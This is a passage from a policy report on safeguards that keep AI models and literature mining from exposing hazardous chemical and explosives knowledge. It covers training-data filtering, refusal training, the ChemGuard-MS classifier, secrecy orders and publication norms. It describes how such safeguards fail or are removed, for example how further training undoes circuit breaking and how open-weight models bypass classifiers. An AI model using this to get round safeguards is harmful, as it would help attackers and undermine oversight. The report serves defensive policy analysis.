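Further training on about 300 million tokens of biology text also failed to restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Safeguards added to finished models had withstood less than a tenth as much training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very many in absolute terms. They think that someone trying to restore the knowledge might find it harder to obtain good text than to pay for the computing. The hazardous-knowledge benchmark and its accompanying datasets, which are fairly harmless substitutes for hazardous information, cost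 more than $200,000 to make.

### More precise filters

A patent may contain a few hazardous passages among pages of harmless chemistry, so filtering by whole document means either losing the harmless text or keeping the hazardous passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving the closely related subject of biology.

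After token filtering, the study's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to cutting the computing to about a thirtieth. Token filtering also removed less biology knowledge for the same loss of medical knowledge. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, but even the largest model tested was tiny by current standards.

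Other researchers have found a similar trend outside natural language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at handling viral proteins but not others, and that larger models tended to lose more of this ability.

In addition to filtering, *DETER* (2026) trains the model against some of the medical text that the filter removed, to make the missing knowledge harder to restore through further training. This worked better when it targeted whole documents than when it targeted individual tokens. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines unwanted knowledge to certain parameters, which the developer later erases. This method worked better than filtering when the classifier had mislabelled documents.

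These studies covered biology or medicine, and none tested explosives. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work best on broad fields of knowledge. Energetic materials are such a field, but documents on quarrying, demolition and car safety share much of their vocabulary with the documents a filter would target, so the filter might remove a lot of useful text. A model may also infer a hazard from harmless documents that a filter would rightly keep. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unanswered question, and the thermoelectrics study gives a reason to take it seriously.

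Filtering training data is most useful against people with little expertise who rely on the information already in an open-weight model. It does much less against someone who can retrain the model on a good collection of documents, and nothing against someone who reads the patents directly. Honest users also lose some information, and they may not realise it is missing.

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that the same methods can also suppress any information a developer or government dislikes, and that Chinese companies already filter politically sensitive text. Publishing what a filter removes would make such abuse easier to detect, but for hazardous chemicals it would also produce a list of what to look for.

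Current practice is well behind the research. Reflection AI filtered sexual content and personal data from the training text for its open-weight model Beam, but postponed filters tailored to individual harms until future models.

### Documents a model retrieves later

Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using documents it retrieves later. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. This is a serious limitation for patents, because a chatbot with a search tool can find a patent that was left out of its training data, and a user can paste one into the chat.

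O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in this situation, since a person could use the same search tool without it. Their argument is good as it applies to finding a document, but it is weaker for understanding one, because a model can also explain the text and answer questions about it.

A model-level safeguard called circuit breaking does better here. It changes the model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing. Models with this safeguard failed to answer the questions even when given the abstract. But further training, even on unrelated text, quickly removed the protection, so a company adapting a model to its own business could disable the safeguard by accident. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave better protection overall than either alone, though no combination withstood every attack tested.

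### Training models to refuse

The most familiar model-level safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of hazardous requests where the correct response is to decline. This takes less compute than retraining from scratch and preserves the model's general knowledge of chemistry. It also leaves the hazardous knowledge in place, so a determined user may still be able to extract it. Refusals mostly stop casual users and people who give up easily.

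In *ChemGuard-MS*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works in chemistry. In June 2026 they asked 22 models about 100 compounds that official lists and other records treat as risky, and about 200 reference compounds that had shown no activity in toxicity tests. One of the questions asked for help with making, preparing or obtaining the compound.

The models gave substantial help in 74.8% of their answers about the risky compounds and explicitly refused in 22.1%. For the reference compounds, they gave substantial help in 90.5% and explicitly refused in 6.1%.

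Whether a model recognises that a compound is regulated is a poor guide to whether it will refuse to help. When asked separately to identify a risky compound, the models mentioned that it was regulated in 64.9% of their answers. They helped in 73.2% of the cases where they had mentioned this and in 77.8% of those where they had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These figures are weak evidence about explosives, because 88.5% of the compounds in the study's database are medicines and psychoactive drugs. Many of those have lawful uses, so some of the help may have been appropriate. Shao and colleagues recorded whether an answer offered substantial help but did not test whether following it would have worked.

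### Judging the compound and the request

Inference-level safeguards usually rely on a classifier, a separate program that checks the request, the answer or both. The model's developer can update it without retraining the main model. But a classifier that blocks any request that names a dangerous chemical will also block a warehouse worker asking how to store it, or a parent asking what to do after a child has swallowed some. Refusing such questions can lead to people being harmed by the chemical.

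ChemGuard-MS tries to avoid this by judging the compound and the requested activity separately. One part checks the compound against official lists, compares its structure and properties with those of known risky compounds, and predicts its effects on the body. The other part sorts the request into one of four classes: describing a compound, protecting people from it, making it, or obtaining it.

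The system allows requests for description or protection whatever the compound. It blocks requests to make or obtain a compound that the first part has flagged, and it holds unclear cases for review. Shao and colleagues tested these rules on 82 risky compounds and 410 reference compounds:

| Request | Compounds | Blocked | Held for review | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make or obtain | Risky | 93.9% | 6.1% | 0% |
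| Make or obtain | Reference | 4.1% | 21.0% | 74.9% |
| Describe | All | 0.6% | 2.8% | 96.6% |
| Protect | All | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The system blocked every request to make or obtain a risky compound and allowed every safety question. The few descriptive requests it blocked used one of two harmless wordings, one about the fields in an approval form and the other about editing a summary.

The system burdens ordinary laboratory work, since it stopped about a quarter of the requests to make or obtain reference compounds. Most of these went to review, where a person could presumably approve them. But if one in 1,000 such requests concerned a risky compound, the system would stop about 250 harmless requests for each risky one. A large company would need many trained reviewers, and users would have to wait for them.

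The results probably overstate how well the system would perform in real use. Shao and colleagues paired each compound with the same 64 request wordings, which they had already examined while developing the system. Real users phrase requests in many more ways. The researchers also simulated the laboratory tools that the system is meant to control.

Screening the compound is also least reliable for unfamiliar chemicals. In a historical test, the researchers checked whether structure and properties alone would have flagged newly controlled substances, using only earlier records. The method caught 57 of 58 substances whose core structure was already on record, but only 33 of 49 with a new core structure. A similar system for explosives would probably recognise well-known ones best, which are also the easiest to look up.

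General-purpose safety classifiers were worse at telling risky compounds from harmless ones. Shao and colleagues tested three on a deliberately difficult set of requests. One restricted 34.1% of the requests about harmless compounds but only 26.0% of those about risky ones. The other two allowed more than 90% of both. A high blocking rate is therefore not enough to show that a classifier can identify risky requests.

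Reviewing more context can reduce false alarms. Anthropic found that its classifier for nuclear topics caught test requests from staff who did not know it was running, but also flagged some harmless conversations about current events. A second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly cleared the harmless ones. This kind of review reduces privacy because it requires a company to examine more of what its users write.

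Checks like these can stop people with little expertise who use a company's own service. They offer no protection when someone runs an open-weight model without them. Campbell and colleagues consider this a major weakness in chemistry, where small models running on ordinary computers can already be useful.

### Verified access

Classifiers block some people who have good reasons for asking. A company could let them through after checking who they are and where they work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining this with filtering, so that the model itself lacks the hazardous knowledge. The company would keep that knowledge in a separate database, which the model could search only for trusted users. A filtered model can still use hazardous information in documents it retrieves. This weakness would become useful, because the company would control what the model retrieved.

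They mention this idea only briefly and did not test it. It would suit hazardous chemicals fairly well, since mining companies, chemical manufacturers and regulators are established organisations that a company can check. It would keep out anonymous users and people who can't show a professional need, but not a trusted employee who intends harm or someone using a stolen account. It also can't work for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

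Verification also takes time and money, and it can shut out small users with a legitimate need. Companies could reduce this burden by leaving safety information open to everyone and verifying users only when they want help making or obtaining something dangerous. ChemGuard-MS makes much the same distinction.

The database would protect only material that is hard to find elsewhere. If a chatbot restricts a public patent to verified users, others can still find it on a patent office's website. Verified access therefore makes more sense for a model's detailed explanations and practical help than for the documents.

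### Company rules and specialist staff

AI companies also set rules on what their models may do. Chen and colleagues write that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reducing the risk that its models help people with basic technical training build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Conventional explosives are not in any of those four categories, so a policy limited to those categories would not cover most of the energetic materials literature.

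Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, with a salary of $245,000 to $285,000, according to a Jerusalem Post article that draws on a BBC report. Applicants needed at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives. OpenAI was offering up to £335,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks.

Specialists can draw finer distinctions than a general moderation team because they know, for example, which questions a blasting engineer would normally ask. But some critics warn that safety work could expose models to more weapons information during training and testing. This risk seems manageable if the company keeps the sensitive tests out of the training data, though outsiders cannot easily check that it does.

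A company's rules bind only that company, and it can change them. The Jerusalem Post notes that no international treaty covers the use of AI in connection with chemical or radiological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits chemical weapons however they are designed, but it does not specify which questions AI companies' models should answer.

### Controls on ingredients

Governments can also restrict the materials a person would need after finding a chemical. In the European Union, the main law for explosives is *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which covers explosives precursors, ingredients that can be made into homemade explosives. It has applied since 1 February 2021, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148*.

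The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) explains that many recent attackers, including those in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017, used explosives made from easily available chemicals. The EU regulation limits the public's access to such chemicals and sets up a system for reporting suspicious transactions throughout the supply chain. Countries can ban sales to the public or, for some substances, issue licences. The Commission's list of the 27 member states and Norway records a ban in 17 countries and a licensing system in eight, and does not specify the approach in the other three.

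These controls work regardless of how a person found the information, so they also apply to users of open-weight models, whom inference-level safeguards can't reach. Reporting can also alert the police to someone who is trying to obtain ingredients, whereas a person whom one chatbot refuses can try another without anyone finding out.

The rules mainly target individuals and small groups. They do little against a state, which can produce its own ingredients, or an employee who misuses a workplace supply, although businesses must report significant thefts and disappearances. The rules also burden shops and online sellers, which have to check buyers and train staff, and members of the public, who lose access to some products or have to apply for a licence.

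The number of attacks the regulation has prevented is hard to estimate, because attackers may give up or choose another method for many reasons, and most of those decisions leave no record. The Commission began an evaluation and held a public consultation from March to June 2025, but its account of the law includes no estimate.

The restrictions also depend on a list of chemicals, which officials have to keep up to date. Mining patents, as in the Swedish pilot project, could help them.

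## Secrecy orders, release reviews and publication norms

Controls on models and ingredients apply once a text is public. Governments, employers and publishers can sometimes act earlier and keep it from becoming public. Their powers vary a lot, and most end at publication.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The US government can keep a patent application secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), a law student's study of the Act, traces it to temporary orders that the government used in both world wars. By 1951 a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the orders then in force, which would have automatically disclosed the inventions, so Congress made the system permanent.

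Staff at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screen applications against a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to a defence agency. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the USPTO must issue a secrecy order if the agency concludes that publication would be "detrimental to the national security". If the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency need only conclude that publication might be detrimental.

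The government keeps the current list of subjects classified. A 1971 version obtained by the Federation of American Scientists included chemical warfare agents but also solar generators and inflatable boats, so inventors can't always tell whether their work is sensitive. Explosives are particularly awkward because the same dynamite is useful to a quarry and an army. Nestor quotes a British brigadier general who asked after the First World War how anyone could distinguish war explosives from commercial ones.

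An inventor under a secrecy order can't publish or discuss the invention without permission. In *Your patent sucks*, a video for inventors, patent attorney Hansen (2026) puts the penalty at a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Each order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it any number of times. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and ask the agency for compensation, though a 1980 congressional report called this right to compensation "more illusory than real". Nestor argues that orders on private inventors may violate the constitutional right to free speech because they forbid speech in advance. Inventors rarely challenge the orders in court, so judges have had few chances to rule on this argument.

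The latest official figures run to fiscal year 2024. Aftergood, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, compiles them from the patent office's reports:

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year end | New orders | Orders rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
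| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

New orders rose almost eightfold in four years. The Navy sponsored 168 of the 356 new orders in 2024, and the Air Force sponsored 113. For fiscal 2025, Hansen gives second-hand figures of 6,543 orders in effect and 18 new ones on private inventors. None of the figures show what the inventions were, so outsiders can't tell how many involved explosives or other hazardous chemicals.

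Even after the increase, secrecy orders affect very few patent applications. Squires (2026), the director of the patent office, told Congress that the office received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2% more than the year before. That implies about 466,000 applications in fiscal 2024, and about one new secrecy order for every 1,300 of them.

A secrecy order is also of little use once the information is public. Under the rules in USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, an inventor can ask the office to lift an order on the grounds that earlier publications have made it futile. US law lets inventors apply for a patent up to a year after publishing, and Nestor points out that a 2013 reform widened this allowance, particularly for disclosures abroad. An inventor may therefore have described the invention in a foreign journal before the office screens the application. The Act does not provide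 for recalling published patents, which include nearly everything a text-mining program would read.

### Release reviews of defence research

Military laboratories and their contractors usually need approval before they publish. Reviewers look for classified information, but they can also withhold unclassified technical data about critical technology with military or space uses, under a Defense Department directive that the patent office also applies. Documents that pass review are marked as approved for public release.

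The Navy cleared the text-mining study by VanGessel and colleagues for release in this way. The clearance covered a paper about methods, with test scores and selected examples. It doesn't imply that the Navy considered every list of chemicals that someone could extract from the same 80,000 paragraphs, which a reviewer would have had no practical way to do. The review binds only people who work for the military or under its contracts, so a university chemist with other funding can publish similar work without it.

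Officials assess one text at a time when they conduct release reviews or impose secrecy orders. A secrecy order also covers other applications that disclose a significant part of the same invention, but this only addresses repeated disclosure. Neither procedure addresses aggregation risk: two papers from different branches of chemistry could each pass review because neither is sensitive on its own, and no official is responsible for comparing them.

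Nobody could compare each new patent with millions of older ones by hand. The text that makes a patent sensitive may also appear decades later. The US rule on classifying compilations lets officials consider a combination, but it doesn't apply to private compilations of published patents.

Keller (2026) calls patent filings the world's largest open-source intelligence database in *Every Patent Is a Spy Report*, an opinion article on a patent-law website. If that is right, their value to an adversary lies largely in the collection as a whole, which neither secrecy orders nor release reviews assess. Before approving a new document, officials could use text mining to check whether it would form a risky combination with published ones, but they would still have no power over the documents already public.

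### A warning from drug discovery

Researchers outside government often have to decide themselves what to publish. In the best-known case involving AI and chemical weapons, the researchers used software to design molecules, not to mine the literature.

In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against chemical and other weapons, held a conference on the security effects of new technology. It invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to discuss how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's researchers had not seriously considered the question before. Their software was normally set to avoid toxic molecules, and as an experiment they set it to favour them.

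In under six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' score threshold. They included several known chemical warfare agents that were not in its training data. Many others were new, and the software predicted that some would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company described the experiment in a short 2022 article with Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. They published it because they thought other people in drug discovery were as unprepared for the question as they had been. The figure of 40,000 probably attracted far more attention than a general statement that AI is dual-use would have.

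"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" does not list the new molecules, and the researchers did not make any of them. They observed that they could erase the list but not the knowledge of how to recreate it. Withholding the list kept the molecules from readers, but it couldn't stop a skilled team from repeating the work.

The four recommended that companies agree on a code of conduct, train their staff and secure their software. They wanted universities to teach ethics to science and computing students, who may never have heard of chemical weapons control. They suggested that developers could let outsiders use a model through a controlled online service and release its code and data only on request. They also proposed a hotline for reporting suspected misuse to the authorities.

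The main criticism is that the molecules' toxicity was predicted but not demonstrated. The software estimated the effects of new molecules from measurements of other molecules, and such estimates are less reliable when the new molecules differ more from the measured ones. The team also did not check whether anyone could make the molecules, and some might be impossible to produce or too unstable to exist. The 40,000 molecules are therefore only proposals, many of which may be worthless.

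The criticism weakens the claim about scale more than the warning itself. If only one proposal in 100 were as toxic as predicted, the list would still contain 400 highly toxic molecules, though nobody could tell which without making and testing them. The presence of known agents on the list suggests that the predictions were better than guesses, but an attacker could already look those agents up. The added danger therefore depends on the new molecules, for which there is no laboratory evidence.

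The result is weak evidence of how well text mining would find hazards. A chemical found in a patent may have more evidence behind it than a designed molecule but is also less likely to be new. The publication decision applies more directly, because a text-mining team could also report that its method works without listing the chemicals it found.

### Codes of conduct for chemists

The Hague Ethical Guidelines were one model for the code of conduct they wanted. Chemists drew up the guidelines in 2015 with help from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the OPCW, the guidelines began as a German initiative and were developed over two workshops, with experts from 24 countries taking part.

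The OPCW brochure *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* (2025) sets out nine elements, including education, safety, and oversight of junior staff. Under the guidelines, chemists should work to prevent the misuse of chemicals and of "scientific knowledge, tools and technologies", and report misuse to the authorities. They should also promote the exchange of scientific and technical information for peaceful purposes.

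A team deciding whether to release a database of hazardous chemicals could cite either duty, and the guidelines give no rule for choosing between them. The guidelines are meant to help companies, universities and professional bodies write their own codes, which can be more specific. They are explicitly not a single set of rules for everyone, and they have no enforcement mechanism of their own.

Still, the guidelines have spread beyond the laboratory. The International Chemical Trade Association, which represents more than 1,300 distributors, endorsed them in January 2022 (OPCW, 2022). Distributors are well placed to notice an odd order, so their support may matter more in practice than that of another learned society. The guidelines grew out of a treaty mainly concerned with toxic chemicals rather than conventional explosives, but the duty to keep chemicals from "illegal, harmful or destructive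 purposes" is broad enough to cover both.

### Journals and restricted archives

A journal can reject a paper or ask its authors to remove details. Some journals also ask authors to declare research that others could misuse, and let editors consult security specialists. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes such checks as weak in biology. A reporting scheme that journals piloted from 2017 to 2019 gave authors a text box to disclose any oversight of dual-use risks. It had no structure for recording how those risks had been assessed, and it left the work to the authors at the point of publication.

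Authors can also avoid a strict journal by posting a preprint, a paper that has not been peer reviewed, on a public server. Sharma and colleagues add that journals have not meaningfully updated their policies since the rise of generative AI. Existing rules in biology focus on particular organisms, so they can miss a new protein that a model has designed. A chemistry policy based on a list of known chemicals could miss new ones in the same way.

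With a restricted archive, researchers can publish a paper but release its sensitive data only to people who apply and give a good reason. The ChemGuard-MS project used one. Restricted archives suit data that other specialists need to check a result but most readers do not need.

The archive's managers have to decide who qualifies for access, and an approved user can still leak the data. Restricted access also slows criticism, because an outside chemist who might notice within minutes that a list is full of errors first needs permission to see it.

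### The OPCW's working group on AI

The OPCW set up a temporary working group on AI for 2025, with 15 members from 14 countries. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), concludes that AI is already changing the areas of chemistry most relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The same tools that speed up legitimate research could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify toxic chemicals.

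The group also thinks someone might break the Convention's rules unintentionally, through ignorance or by trusting a program's output too much. It is particularly concerned about combining AI with automated laboratories. These laboratories are still mainly in advanced research institutions, but they are becoming easier to buy and to operate remotely. If they reduce the need for skilled chemists, authorities may lose some of the signs they now look for when they suspect a weapons programme.

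The group recommends that the OPCW develop a list of misuse indicators and share it with governments. It offers four possible ones:

- acquiring or making toxic or treaty-listed chemicals, or new variants of them, without a legitimate context
- unusual patterns of queries on platforms that plan chemical production
- anonymous automated access for sensitive queries
- rapid development of new precursors or intermediate chemicals

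The group offers these as examples for experts to discuss at workshops and gives no evidence of how well they would work. The query indicators could give the earliest warning, but they are ambiguous because original research often involves unusual queries and a company may hide its identity to protect a trade secret. Only the platform's owner can see the queries, so a government would need the owner's cooperation. Someone who runs a model on a private computer or reads already downloaded patents would leave no queries to examine.

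The group recommends that OPCW staff and outside experts periodically assess AI, with formal tracking of automated laboratories. The OPCW should keep a current list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical production, especially tools the public can use without verification. It should also build partnerships with publishers and journals so that AI developers learn about the Convention. The group does not propose that journals screen papers for it.

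The group had to assess six technical areas, which did not include mining technical literature. It mentions such mining mainly as something inspectors might do, suggesting that they use open-source data to support verification. The group also wants the OPCW to explore using AI to map the chemicals related to known warfare agents, to prepare for future threats. A detailed map would also be useful to an attacker, so the OPCW would have to decide what to publish.

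### Screening preprints in biology

Sharma and colleagues tested a more direct kind of monitoring on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 for terms based on official lists of sensitive research, and found matches in 2,361 (4.5%). A language model then scored the 1,000 most recent matches from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria.

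The model scored each of the 1,000 preprints three times, and the researchers flagged the 232 whose average score reached 3 on at least one criterion.

That 23% applies only to preprints the keyword search had already selected as the most likely to raise concern, not to all biology preprints. If the model had flagged the remaining 1,361 at the same rate, the total would have been about 550, or 1% of the collection. Over two years, that is fewer than one a day, which a small team of specialists could review.

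However, the scores depended heavily on the model. The 1,000 preprints averaged 1.16 across all criteria with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but 0.19 with an open-weight model. GPT-4.1's scores also varied between runs, and their consistency reached the usual minimum for exploratory work on only 8 of the 17 criteria. They were least consistent on criteria about practical detail, which would matter most for a decision to restrict a paper.

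Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the results against human judgements on a large scale. They also read no full texts, where most of the practical detail would be, and the keyword search misses sensitive work that uses other words. A flag shows only that an abstract discusses a sensitive subject, not that the paper would help anyone cause harm, and many of the flagged papers may have had public health aims.

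The screening assessed each preprint separately, so, like secrecy orders, it can miss risks that arise only when documents are combined. It could also create an attention hazard, since a published list of flagged papers would direct readers to them. Sharma and colleagues name one flagged paper as an example, although they describe its purpose as legitimate.

### Releasing a method, a finding or an index

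People who favour openness have good evidence from this field. Specialists could identify the weaknesses of the explosives classifiers because the researchers published the classifiers' errors. Regulators and workers who handle chemicals need to know which ones are hazardous. Secrecy also makes exaggerated claims harder to correct. Because Urbina and colleagues kept their new molecules private, outside chemists couldn't estimate how many were plausible.

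Removing old documents would probably do little good. A patent may exist in the databases of several countries and in private collections, so deleting it from one website leaves many copies. Anyone who compared an old copy of the database with the new one could see exactly what officials had removed, which would give a determined searcher a short list of texts that a government considered dangerous. Removal would also take the document away from honest readers who relied on the official version.

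These arguments are much weaker for a new index that ranks hazardous chemicals by their usefulness for causing harm. Nobody needs to create such an index, and releasing it would give readers the results of a search they would otherwise have to carry out and check themselves. Readers of a paper on the method still have to gather the texts, run the software and discard the nonsense. A finding, such as the fact that embeddings group explosives together, shows policymakers what is possible without identifying which chemicals an attacker should use.

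Sharma and colleagues favour a similar division for biology, with open summaries of scientific contributions and controlled access to high-risk methods. For text mining, the results may need more protection than the method, because researchers have already published the method and it has many harmless uses. A regulator who needs the index can get it through a restricted archive. The team can widen access later if the index proves harmless, but it can't take back a public release.

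Withholding an index protects people only while the index is hard to rebuild. In 2019, rebuilding one took a specialist team and a good deal of manual checking. A capable language model could now do more of that work, so withholding an index probably protects people for less time than it did then.
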